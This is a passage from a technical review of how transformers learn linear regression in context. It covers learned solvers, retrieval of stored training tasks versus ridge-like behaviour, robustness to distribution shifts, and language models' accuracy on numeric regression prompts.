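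The algorithms these models learn need not be in any textbook. When Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear-attention models on prompts with different noise levels, the models outperformed both GD++ and several baselines built on ridge regression. Models with only four adjustable numbers per layer did as well as those with full matrices. Their updates include a term like momentum, which carries over part of earlier gradients, and a step that rescales the outputs:

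$$y_i \leftarrow \Big(1 + \omega \sum_j y_j^2\Big)\, y_i$$

With a negative $\omega$, this step shrinks the outputs more when they are large, as they tend to be on noisier prompts. Ridge regression has a similar effect, multiplying the least-squares weights by roughly $k/(k+\sigma^2)$ on long prompts with standard inputs and weights. A layer can therefore approximately correct for the noise without estimating the noise level separately.

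### The closed form in one dimension

An exact solution requires division, which attention doesn't perform. For a straight line fitted to one-dimensional inputs, the least-squares prediction is

$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}(x_q - \bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the prompt averages, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the outputs. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, constructs a two-layer network with linear attention that computes this formula approximately. It divides by means of layer normalisation, a standard operation that subtracts the mean from a token's vector and divides the result by its standard deviation.

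The first layer subtracts the averages. The second produces the vector $(V, s, -s, -V)$, where $s$ is a tiny multiple of $C(x_q - \bar x)$. Because $s$ is tiny, the standard deviation of the four entries is almost exactly $V/\sqrt{2}$, and normalisation turns $s$ into $\sqrt{2}\,s/V$. For example, with $V = 2$ and $s = 0.003$, the second entry becomes 0.0021. The output layer then multiplies the result by a large constant to restore its scale.

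This network works only for long prompts, because the query is mixed into the averages. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) removes this limitation by masking the query. In both studies, Hagiwara also trained ten networks of this size on noisy prompts with 50 examples. The training target was the least-squares prediction, and a penalty on some of the weights encouraged simple solutions.

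If a trained network divides in the proposed way, one over the standard deviation in its second normalisation step should vary from prompt to prompt in proportion to $1/V$. The correlation between these two quantities exceeds 0.9 in only two of the ten runs in each study. In the study without the mask, the most accurate run has a correlation of 0.51. In the study with the mask, the most accurate run has a correlation of 0.97 and a mean squared difference from least squares of 0.000058. Other runs with correlations below 0.5 still have errors below 0.0001.

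Networks with the same architecture and the same kind of training data therefore seem to reach nearly the same predictions by different methods. Hagiwara acknowledges there may be other solvers. Even the best run doesn't follow the construction exactly. Its main output cell contains several terms that aren't in the formula, and the other cells cancel them.

Gradient descent with a well-chosen step size has an error of 0.043 after one step and 0.000061 after four, so it needs four steps to reach an error comparable to the best trained network's. Hagiwara argues that two layers are probably too few to run four steps, and Hagiwara's construction needs three layers for two steps.

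This argument makes plain gradient descent unlikely, but the transformer may approximate division by $V$ rather than compute it exactly. With 50 standard Gaussian inputs, $V$ is usually between 0.6 and 1.4, and a low-degree polynomial approximates $1/V$ well over that range. Two Newton iterations produce such a polynomial and give the same result as four gradient steps. Prompts whose inputs have twice the standard deviation would distinguish exact division from the polynomial, because $V$ would be about 4. Exact division would still give the right slope, but the polynomial that suits $V = 1$ would multiply the error in the slope by $(1-4)^4 = 81$.

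## Are they retrieving tasks stored during training?

Transformers trained on a short list of tasks retrieve tasks from that list. When the list has tens of thousands of tasks, they instead predict much like ridge regression, even on tasks that weren't on the list.

A model could retrieve tasks by storing the weight vectors from its training and using the prompt only to find the one that fits. A neighbour rule instead looks up examples in the prompt. The evidence against neighbour averaging doesn't count against task retrieval, because a model that has stored a suitable $w$ predicts $w^\top x_q$, which is linear in the query, can lie outside the range of the example outputs, and is correct in every orthant.

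### The nearest training task is too far away

Garg and colleagues calculated how well a model could do if it always found the closest weight vector it had seen in training. If $S$ is the set of training vectors and $w_*$ is a new task, the expected normalised error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{w \in S} \frac{\|w - w_*\|^2}{d}\right]$$

In simulations, the closest of the 32 million weight vectors used to train the standard model leaves an error of 0.216, but the model's error after 40 examples is 0.0006. Another model was trained on only 10,000 weight vectors, with new inputs in every prompt. The closest of those vectors leaves an error of 0.505, yet this model's error is close to the standard model's.

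Storing more tasks would reduce this error very little. In 20 dimensions, halving it takes about a thousand ($2^{10}$) times as many stored vectors. By that estimate, an error of 0.0006 would require more than $10^{25}$ times as many vectors as the standard model was trained on.

The check assumes the model uses a single stored vector. A blend of several vectors could lie much closer to the new task, but the model would have to fit the blend's proportions to the examples, which is already a form of regression.

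### The best way to use a stored list

Suppose the training tasks are $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, all equally likely, and the outputs have Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training prompts is then the stored-task estimator, also called dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error). It predicts $\hat w^\top x_q$ with

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/(2\sigma^2)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} e^{-E_l/(2\sigma^2)}}$$

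Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of the stored task $w^{(i)}$ on the examples in the prompt. The weight $p_i$ of a task falls exponentially with this error.

For example, suppose the list contains two tasks, $(2,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The earlier prompt has outputs 2 and 1 for the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The first task fits perfectly and the second has a total squared error of 2, so their weights have the ratio 1 to $e^{-4}$, or 98% to 2%. For the query $(-1,2)$, the two tasks predict $-4$ and 1, and the weighted average is $-3.91$.

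Now suppose the hidden task is $(0,2)$, which isn't on the list. The outputs become 0 and 2, and the squared errors of the stored tasks are 5 and 1. The estimator puts over 99.9% of its weight on $(1,1)$.

| Hidden task | True answer | Stored-task estimator | Ridge, $\lambda = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,-1)$, on the list | −4 | −3.91 | −2.34 |
| $(0,2)$, not on the list | 4 | 1.00 | 2.48 |

Retrieval is more accurate for a task on the list because it needs only enough information to choose between two candidates. For the other task, more examples from varied inputs bring the ridge prediction closer to 4, but they only increase the probability that the stored-task estimator assigns to the wrong task.

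### From retrieval to ridge regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used this contrast to find out what a trained model does. Their problems had 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples and noise of variance 0.25. They drew a list of $M$ tasks from a standard Gaussian and kept it fixed during training. Each training prompt used a random task from the list, with new inputs and new noise. The main model had 8 layers and trained on 128 million prompts.

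They then compared its predictions with those of the stored-task estimator and of ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.25$, the optimal method for new Gaussian tasks. With up to about 64 training tasks, the model's error closely matches that of the stored-task estimator. It is optimal on the training tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, the model's predictions become less like the stored-task estimator's and more like ridge regression's on both kinds of task.

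A second test used tasks halfway between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the model again did no better on them than the stored-task estimator. With 1,024 it did better, but not as well as ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

These results alone could reflect too little training, since a longer list leaves fewer prompts for each task. Raventós and colleagues therefore doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per training step without changing the list. The extra training strengthened retrieval only up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks. From $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks onwards, it moved the predictions closer to ridge regression. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold.

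Above the threshold, the model does worse on its training objective than retrieval would. By a rough calculation, a dozen examples are usually enough to identify one of 32,768 stored tasks, and a model that retrieved it would then predict almost perfectly, apart from the noise. By comparison, ridge regression still has a normalised error of about 0.03 after 16 examples.

This makes the match with ridge regression more informative than the earlier matches. In the earlier experiments, ridge regression minimised the training loss. When the list of training tasks is finite, retrieval minimises it instead, so something about the network or the way it trains must favour ridge regression.

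The threshold is the number of training tasks above which further training on the same list no longer moves the model towards retrieval. A model trained on fewer tasks can still handle new ones. Garg and colleagues' model did so after training on 10,000 tasks, which is below the threshold in 8 dimensions.

Raventós and colleagues also considered whether the transformer might be retrieving imprecisely stored tasks. They built an estimator that replaced each stored task with a small Gaussian cloud, using the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this estimator with $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, so imprecise storage of this kind is not enough to explain its performance.

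### What moves the threshold

A smaller model, with 4 layers and internal vectors half as long, has a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. By a standard count it has about one eighth of the main model's parameters, and its threshold is also about one eighth as high. This would fit the idea that a larger model can memorise a longer list of tasks. Widening or deepening the small model also raised its threshold, but widening the main model did not.

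Weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's own weights small during training, lowers the threshold. But stronger weight decay also leaves the model further from ridge regression once the list is long enough.

The threshold rises only moderately with the dimension of the problem. Raventós and colleagues used a larger, 12-layer model for this comparison, scaled the prompt length with the dimension, and kept the signal-to-noise ratio fixed. The threshold was roughly $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions, $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32, doubling each time the dimension did.

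Retrieval works far worse in higher dimensions. By the estimate used for Garg and colleagues' check, the closest of $2^{20}$ (about a million) stored tasks leaves a normalised error of about 0.05 in 8 dimensions and about 0.5 in 32. The transformer trained on $2^{20}$ tasks, however, stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested.

### What linear attention can remember

Lu, Letey and colleagues published an exact theory for linear attention in 2024, *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. A short calculation for a single layer shows why the number of training tasks matters there. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the training prompts have $N$ examples. The layer with the lowest training loss then predicts

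$$\hat y = x_q^\top R\left[\Big(1+\frac{1}{N}\Big)R + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(R)+\sigma^2}{N}I\right]^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i y_i x_i\Big), \qquad R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w^{(m)}w^{(m)\top}$$

The list of tasks affects the prediction only through the matrix $R$. Reversing the sign of any task on the list leaves $R$ unchanged, so the layer can't store individual tasks. It can only learn which directions the tasks tend to lie in.

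If there are fewer training tasks than dimensions, the tasks span only part of the space, and the layer predicts zero weight in the remaining directions. A layer trained on 4 tasks in 8 dimensions therefore misses at least half of a typical new task. As the number of training tasks grows, $R$ approaches the identity matrix, and the layer approaches the single gradient step it would learn from unlimited tasks. The number of tasks needed for this grows in proportion to the dimension, as the threshold did in the transformer experiments.

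The calculation doesn't explain where that threshold lies, though. With 1,024 tasks in 8 dimensions, the eigenvalues of $R$ are already within about 20% of 1, but the deep softmax model still moves towards retrieval with more training. Its ability to recall particular tasks must come from something a single linear layer lacks.

### Competition during training

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied the same choice with Markov chains instead of regression. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on 512-symbol sequences from a fixed list of 4 to 2,048 chains.

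A model can predict the next symbol by retrieval, which weights the stored chains by how well they fit the sequence, or by inference, which counts how often one symbol followed another in the prompt. Each method has a cruder version that considers only the overall frequency of each symbol. Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of these four methods reproduced the trained models' predictions almost perfectly.

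To test for retrieval separately, Park and colleagues gave the model a sequence from a new chain. They then compared the transition probabilities implied by its predictions with those of the chains in the training list and those of an equally long list of unfamiliar chains. A model that infers the chain from the prompt alone should be about equally close to both lists, but models trained on short lists were closer to the training list. They could also reconstruct the stored chains from the feed-forward neurons of models in a retrieval phase, which is more direct evidence of storage than a match between predictions.

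With a list of medium length, the model starts training with retrieval, switches to inference and then slowly returns to retrieval. With 64 chains, the return begins after about 1,000 training steps. Park and colleagues explain this as a competition in which the model learns inference sooner than accurate retrieval, but retrieval eventually has the lower training loss. They fitted the weights of the four methods on the training chains alone, and these weights predicted the rise in error on new chains.

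A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains for accurate inference to appear. The wider model could presumably carry out inference as well, so they conclude that it learns retrieval faster.

### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) expressed this competition as a formula in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They assume that training favours methods that fit the training prompts well and penalises complex ones. A program for retrieval has to include every training task, so it gets longer as tasks are added, while a program for ridge regression stays the same length.

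After $T$ training steps on $M$ tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of retrieval is

$$\eta = \gamma\, T^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - \Delta K(M)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower retrieval's training loss is than the other method's. $\Delta K$ is the difference in complexity between the two methods, estimated by compressing the code and data each method needs and raising the compressed sizes to a power $\beta$. The predicted output is a weighted average of the two methods' outputs, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on retrieval.

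Early in training the first term is small, so the simpler method is favoured. As $T$ grows, the advantage in loss accumulates and retrieval can overtake. The two are equally favoured when

$$T = \left(\frac{\Delta K(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple the training time needed. For very long lists, the two methods may make such similar predictions that $\Delta L$ almost vanishes, and the training time could become effectively infinite.

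Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the models' outputs across 11 training runs at a time. On linear regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions, including those from combinations of list length and training time that they hadn't used for fitting. It also worked well for two other problems, including predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. In models with wider feed-forward layers, the fitted $\beta$ was lower, which corresponds to a smaller penalty on memorisation.

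This is strong evidence that the two terms describe how behaviour changes with training, but weaker evidence about why it changes. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that compressed file size is a crude measure of how complex a method is for a transformer. In three of their classification settings, they had to multiply the code size of the non-retrieval method by five to get a good fit. They tested the formula's predictions only on prompts from the training tasks. Carroll and colleagues derived a similar formula for linear regression from a different theory, but used it only qualitatively.

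The formula also changes what it means to call these models Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues call the ridge-like behaviour non-Bayesian because retrieval is the optimal predictor for the training list. Wurgaft and colleagues count the same behaviour as approximately Bayesian, given a prior that favours simple methods. The two groups agree on what the model predicts but disagree about which prior to use as the standard.

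### Does longer training bring retrieval back?

When Raventós and colleagues' small model is trained on a list of tasks of intermediate length, its distance from ridge regression on new tasks first falls, then rises as the model turns to retrieval. For lists of up to 1,024 tasks, the training time before this rise grows as about $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly double it.

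Above the threshold, they found no reversal. They trained the small model on up to eight times as much data, or about 250,000 prompts per task for a list of 4,096 tasks, and its predictions on new tasks kept moving towards those of ridge regression. If the earlier trend had continued, the turning point for 4,096 tasks would have come only about twice as late as for 1,024.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that such models only get closer to ridge regression. They measured relative distance, which compares how far the predictions are from retrieval and from ridge regression. In their regression models with 256 and 512 tasks, the predictions approached both over 100,000 steps, but approached retrieval faster. They expect that the model would eventually move away from ridge regression at any list length they examined, though this might take very long training.

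This objection is weaker than they suggest. Lists of 256 and 512 tasks are well below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found, even for the small model, so both accounts predict a return to retrieval at those sizes. A rise in relative distance is also compatible with the original observation. If the distance from ridge regression falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while the distance from retrieval falls from 0.12 to 0.06, the model has moved closer to ridge regression but is now closer to retrieval than to ridge regression.

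The two groups also found different growth rates. Raventós and colleagues found that the time until the drift towards retrieval begins grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, in the urn problem, the time until the drift is halfway complete, when the model is equally close to retrieval and the alternative, grows faster than the number of tasks. These rates aren't directly comparable because the groups timed different points in the drift.

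The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, complicates any extrapolation. At a constant learning rate, some of Wurgaft and colleagues' models stopped partway between the two methods. Gradually lowering the rate could bring them closer to full retrieval, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, this worked when the rate rose over the first 500 training steps, but not when it rose over the first 5,000. A model may therefore stay close to ridge regression because of its training schedule, even if retrieval would give it a lower loss.

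## Does the match survive inputs, weights and prompt lengths not seen in training?

The match holds only for some changes from training. A transformer trained on standard prompts still predicts much like least squares when the task weights are two or three times as large, or when the inputs lie in a random subspace. Its error rises sharply when the inputs are much larger or smaller than in training, and a model trained on inputs from half of the space fails on the other half.

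Tests on unfamiliar prompts are informative because least squares makes no assumption about where the inputs or weights come from. It recovers $w$ exactly if the outputs are noiseless and there are at least as many independent examples as dimensions. A network that ran least squares on any prompt would therefore have almost no error on unfamiliar ones, whereas a network that had only learned a good approximation for typical prompts could fail on them.

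But the change must leave the best prediction the same. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) point out in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* that new inputs meet this condition but added noise doesn't, because noise makes ridge regression the best method. Hill and colleagues found the reverse of the earlier noise result. A model trained on noisy outputs predicts much like ridge regression on noiseless prompts, where least squares would be better.

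### Rescaled, flattened and skewed inputs

Garg and colleagues tested their standard 20-dimensional model on prompts they had changed in several ways. The table gives the errors for 40 examples, where least squares has no error.

| Change to the prompts | Transformer | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 | 1 |
| Inputs in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.00057 | 1 |
| Weights × 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.11 |
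| Weights × 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.25 |
| Weights × 2 | 0.0016 | 4 |
| Weights × 3 | 0.0278 | 9 |
| Inputs × 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Inputs × 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| Inputs × 2 | 0.043 | 4 |
| Inputs × 3 | 0.58 | 9 |
| Inputs with very unequal variances | levels off after 10 examples | 1 |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that the reported errors were not corrected for changes in the size of the outputs. Garg and colleagues define their error as the squared error divided by $d$ and don't mention any other correction. If they made none, the error of 0.58 for tripled inputs is about 6% of the outputs' variance, while the error of 0.30 for inputs at a third of their size is nearly three times the error from always predicting zero. An iterative solver that stopped too early on small inputs would have a smaller error than this, because its predictions would only be too close to zero.

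Tripling the inputs makes the outputs as large as tripling the weights does, but the error is about 20 times higher. The size of the outputs therefore can't explain most of the failure. Scaling only the query to between one sixteenth and twice its normal size hardly raises the error.

The transformer did much better on the subspace test. With inputs in a 10-dimensional subspace, least squares needs only 10 examples, and the transformer's error is 0.036 after 10 examples and 0.0014 after 20. These errors are roughly double those on standard prompts with the same ratio of examples to dimensions. Between 10 and 20 examples, each new input is a combination of earlier ones, which almost never happens on full-dimensional prompts. Training had included such inputs, though, because the curriculum set some coordinates to zero during the first 30,000 of 500,000 steps. Those subspaces followed the coordinate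 axes, while the test used random ones.

For the skewed inputs, Garg and colleagues gave the $i$-th direction a variance proportional to $1/i^2$ and rotated the directions at random. The largest variance is 400 times the smallest, and the first 10 directions account for 97% of the outputs' variance. The transformer's error stays close to that of least squares for the first 10 examples, then stops falling. In most cases it is still less than half the error of the nearest-neighbour baseline.

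By a rough calculation, the 20 or so Newton iterations that best matched the late layers of Fu and colleagues' model would reduce the error on the skewed inputs to about 0.001 after 40 examples, which is below this plateau. The standard model therefore doesn't contain a Newton solver that works equally well on any inputs, even if its layers converge at a rate similar to Newton's on familiar ones.

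### Why new weights are easier than new inputs

The single linear attention layer analysed by Zhang and colleagues shows the same asymmetry in a form simple enough to calculate. After training on long prompts whose inputs have covariance $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$, the layer multiplies the average of $y_i x_i$ by the fixed matrix $\Lambda_{\text{train}}^{-1}$. On a long test prompt with input covariance $\Lambda_{\text{test}}$, that average is close to $\Lambda_{\text{test}}w$, so the prediction is approximately

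$$\hat y \approx x_q^\top \Lambda_{\text{train}}^{-1}\Lambda_{\text{test}}\, w$$

The two matrices cancel only when the inputs have the same covariance in the test prompts as in training. The prediction is then right for any $w$ and any query chosen independently of the examples. Suppose instead that the two input coordinates had variances 4 and 0.25 in training and the test prompts swap them. The layer then multiplies the first weight by $0.25/4 \approx 0.06$ and the second by $4/0.25 = 16$.

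Tripling all the inputs makes every weight nine times too large, which makes the squared error 64 times the outputs' variance. The corresponding error for Garg and colleagues' transformer was about 6% of the variance, so the deeper model adjusts to the scale of the prompt, but imperfectly.

### Weights far outside the training range

A softmax transformer tolerates new weights only within limits. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained more than 30 small models on functions of the form $f(x) = ax + b$, where $x$ is a single number. In their basic setting, $a$, $b$ and $x$ each have a standard deviation of 1. They then drew $a$ and $b$ from wider distributions and averaged the squared error over prompt lengths, leaving out the first two predictions.

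| Standard deviation of $a$ and $b$ | 12-layer transformer | Three neighbours | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 19.22 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.09 | 52.23 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 4.01 | 199.31 |

When the weights have a standard deviation of 3, the transformer's error is under 2% of the error from always predicting zero, which fits Garg and colleagues' good results for weights of the same size. At a standard deviation of 10, it is 37%. Naim and colleagues say this contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that new weights do no harm, but that claim is about a linear attention layer, whose predictions grow in proportion to the outputs in the prompt.

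Naim and colleagues conclude that their models don't perform linear regression. The same data are also evidence against neighbour averaging. If all the outputs in a prompt become ten times as large, the predictions of least squares and three-neighbour averaging do too, so neither loses accuracy relative to the size of the outputs. The error of three-neighbour averaging stays between 1% and 3% of the last column. This method beats the transformer on large weights because the inputs are one-dimensional, which makes near neighbours plentiful, and because its relative accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs.

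The transformers' predictions stop growing at certain values, which Naim and colleagues call boundary values. These often lie near the largest and smallest outputs in training, and the researchers conjecture that the model memorises those extremes. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 models normalise each final vector to a standard size before the linear readout, so the trained weights limit the size of any prediction. Nothing in training pushes that limit far above the training outputs. Least-squares predictions have no such limit, so no network of this design can match them for every possible prompt.

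### Training on half of the input space

In a harder test, Hill and colleagues trained their transformer only on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional input space. They then tested it on new prompts with inputs from that subspace, from the orthogonal 10-dimensional subspace and from the whole space.

Least squares works once it has 10 examples for either half of the space, or 20 for the whole space. The transformer does well in the half it was trained on but has large errors elsewhere. In blends of the two halves, its error rose gradually as the share of the unfamiliar half increased. Adding noise to the training outputs didn't prevent these large errors outside the training half.

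The transformer isn't simply running least squares while ignoring the part of each input that lies outside the training half. Hill and colleagues tested this explanation by projecting the inputs onto the training half and fitting least squares to the result, and the transformer's errors differ from those of this projected method. On prompts entirely from the other half, the projected inputs are all zero, so the method predicts 0. On prompts from the whole space, the ignored part of the input acts as noise, and the formula for noisy least squares gives a normalised error of about 0.67 after 40 examples.

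They also restricted the weights instead of the inputs. A model trained on weight vectors from one half of the dimensions fails when the true weights lie in the other half. This is weaker evidence against a least-squares routine, because ordinary least squares is no longer the best method for the training prompts. A method that uses the restriction needs only 10 examples instead of 20, but should fail when the restriction no longer holds. The trained models do use it. With weights restricted to 5, 10 or 15 dimensions, their error levels off after about that many examples. The weight vectors implied by the 10-dimensional model's predictions are also almost nine times as long in the training half as in the other.

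Hill and colleagues name a 2024 study by Goddard and colleagues as the closest to their own because it also tests transformers on regression prompts unlike those in training. Hill and colleagues say their study differs by using test prompts that lie outside the span of the training data.

### Did training give the model any reason to succeed?

The strongest reply to the input experiment is that the training loss never depended on predictions in the missing half. Suppose every training input has the form $(a, 0)$, and compare least squares with a method that adds 100 times the query's second coordinate to the least-squares prediction. The two methods have exactly the same training loss because they differ only on inputs that never occur in training.

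The theorems of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz make this precise. They prove that the model with the lowest expected loss equals ridge regression, or minimum-norm least squares without noise, on almost every prompt that the training distribution can produce. Outside that set, behaviour depends on the architecture and the way it trains. The failure in the missing half is therefore good evidence against a general least-squares routine, but no evidence that the model falls short of the optimum on its training distribution. (There may be a small leak: Hill and colleagues don't say whether their curriculum sets coordinates to zero before or after the projection, so early training may have included some inputs from outside the half.)

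The reply doesn't make the result trivial, since many partly general routines would have passed the test. Suppose the network applied a fixed linear map to each input and then ran exact least squares on the mapped inputs. The map might badly distort the unfamiliar half, but least squares would still give exact answers after 10 examples if the 10 directions stayed linearly independent, because the fitted weights would compensate for the distortion. A network that fails on prompts taken entirely from the other half must therefore do something more sensitive to the geometry of its inputs. The errors on rescaled inputs also suggest this.

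When inputs are tripled, a model's predictions can be useless without any measurable effect on its training loss, because training will practically never produce such a prompt. In 20 dimensions, 40 standard Gaussian inputs have a total squared length of about 800, with a standard deviation of 40, and tripling them raises the total to about 7,200. A perfectly optimal model would still have to match least squares at every scale, because Gaussian inputs can in principle take any value.

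### A mark of familiar prompts inside the network

Hill and colleagues also checked whether the network's internal vectors differ between familiar prompts and prompts from the other half. For each prompt, they collected the final-layer vectors at all input positions and found the directions that account for most of the vectors' size. On familiar prompts, two directions dominate and are nearly the same for every prompt. On prompts from the other half, the vectors spread over more directions, which vary from prompt to prompt.

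A detector based on this measures how closely each prompt's two main directions match a reference pair, then checks whether the prompt falls inside the region that should contain 95% of familiar prompts. The table gives the share of new prompts that fell inside that region.

| Model trained on | Prompts from the training half | Prompts from the other half |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 94% | 19% |
| The whole space | 91% | 93% |

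In the second row, which serves as a control, a model trained on the whole space treats both halves alike, so the unusual vectors don't come from any property of the other half itself.

The pattern distinguishes unfamiliar prompts from familiar ones but doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. The final layer only has to deliver one number per input, so two dominant directions would be unsurprising whatever method the earlier layers used. Hill and colleagues also report higher errors on prompts with a weaker match, but they pool both halves in that calculation. The halves differ in both match and error, so pooling them would produce a correlation even if match and error were unrelated within each half.

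### Does the architecture matter?

If training determines behaviour only on familiar prompts, two architectures could match least squares equally well on those prompts and differ on others. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz compared GPT-2-style transformers with set-based networks, which process each example separately, average the results, and combine that average with the query. Like least squares, such a network gives the same prediction whatever the order of the examples.

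They trained both on 10-dimensional standard inputs, then moved the mean of every coordinate from 0 to either 2, which they call a mild shift, or 4. Even the mild shift is large relative to the training inputs. It raises an input's average squared length from 10 to 50, and only about one training input in four million is that long.

The set-based networks learn from the prompt but are less accurate than the transformers, even on familiar inputs. Under the mild shift, the transformers' errors grow more gradually, while the set-based networks' errors become erratic. Under the severe shift, neither type of model learns from the examples. Accuracy on familiar prompts didn't predict which models would handle the shifts best, so a closer match with least squares in training isn't evidence of a more general method.

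### Prompts longer than those in training

Least squares also works for any number of examples, but the evidence on longer prompts is mostly theoretical. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error of their linear layer is at most of order $1/k + 1/N^2$, where $k$ is the length of the test prompt and $N$ that of the training prompts. The second term is the error, mentioned earlier, that longer test prompts don't remove. For standard inputs in 20 dimensions, their formula gives these normalised errors:

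| Examples in the test prompt | Trained on 20 | Trained on 40 | Step size chosen for the test length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.02 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0 |

The step size learned in training is too small for longer prompts and too large for shorter ones. On shorter prompts, the layer trained on 40-example prompts does slightly worse than always predicting zero. Garg and colleagues avoid this problem with shorter prompts by training on every prefix of the prompt.

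They report errors only up to 40 examples, about the length of their training prompts, and Hill and colleagues use the same length. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector to the token at each position, and training never updates the vectors for positions beyond the training length. If the model failed on longer prompts, the cause might be those vectors rather than the way it combines examples. Networks without position vectors, such as the set-based ones, would avoid this problem.

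### Which failures wider training removes

Training on several input scales removes much of the sensitivity to scale. Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on standard inputs multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 and tested it at factors from 0.5 to 10. Its errors grew far less than those of models trained on a single scale. Garg and colleagues found no clear trend with model size for rescaled inputs, although larger models usually performed better on skewed ones.

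Training on varied prompts also helps with unequal variances, provided the network is deep enough to use that variety. Zhang and colleagues report that large softmax transformers handle new covariances better than the linear layer does, especially after training on prompts with many different covariances. This fits the earlier finding that Fu and colleagues' model handled unequal variances when its training prompts had them.

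The linear layer remains brittle even after varied training because it applies the same correction factor to every prompt. Suppose half of its long training prompts have inputs of variance 1 and half have inputs of variance 4. The right factor is 1 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, but the single factor with the lowest expected squared error is about 0.26. That is nearly right for the larger inputs, but on the smaller ones it shrinks the estimated weights to about a quarter of their true size.

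Training on a wider distribution can also reduce precision. Naim and colleagues trained one six-layer model on weights between −5 and 5 and another on standard weights. At a test standard deviation of 10, the first model's error was about 12% of the error from always predicting zero, compared with 44% for the second. On standard test weights, however, the first model's error was 0.02, compared with 0.0 for the second. When they widened the training distribution of both inputs and weights to a standard deviation of 100, errors on standard prompts became large.

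Naim and colleagues present this as a dilemma between precision and generality, but the training loss may cause much of it. With inputs and weights of that size, a typical output is around 10,000, so an error of 0.1% is about 10. That is several times larger than a typical output on a standard prompt, so squared-error training puts little weight on accuracy for prompts with small outputs. Training with each prompt's loss divided by the variance of its outputs would show whether the trade-off comes from the loss or from the network.

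## Do pretrained language models behave like these estimators?

On simple linear tasks, the best language models of 2024 predicted almost as accurately as least squares and far more accurately than a nearest-neighbour rule. On new Boolean functions, the models tested in 2023 did about as well as a nearest-neighbour rule. Most of these experiments measure errors rather than agreement with a particular estimator, and the models are several generations old.

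### What changes with a language model

Garg and colleagues trained their transformers on millions of regression prompts from a known distribution. A language model is trained mostly on ordinary text, so its implicit prior over functions is unknown. Without a known prior, there is no Bayes-optimal predictor to compare the model with, and least squares is only one reasonable baseline. The training text may also contain the test functions.

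The number format causes another problem. A language model reads a number such as −81.93 as several tokens and writes its prediction one token at a time. At a sampling temperature of 0, it writes the most probable token at each step. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, so even a model with exactly the right probabilities may not print it. Suppose a model that writes one digit per token gives the answer 12 a probability of 40%, 25 a probability of 35% and 27 a probability of 25%. The mean is 20.3 and the most probable answer is 12, but the model writes 25, because the first digit is a 2 with probability 60% and the most probable digit after that is a 5.

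Whether the model may write out its reasoning or run code also matters. A model that writes and runs a regression program can match least squares perfectly, but that match is not evidence of what the network itself computes from the examples. In the regression and Boolean tests described here, the researchers asked the models for the answer directly.

### Linear functions written as text

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, tested 12 language models in their main experiments, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Each prompt began with an instruction to give only a best estimate, followed by 50 noiseless examples. Each example was a short list such as "Feature 0: -2.06" and "Output: -81.93", with numbers rounded to two decimals. The baselines used the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library.

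The table gives mean absolute errors over 100 prompts with three features, only one of which affects the output. The last row is calculated from the distribution of the tasks.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |
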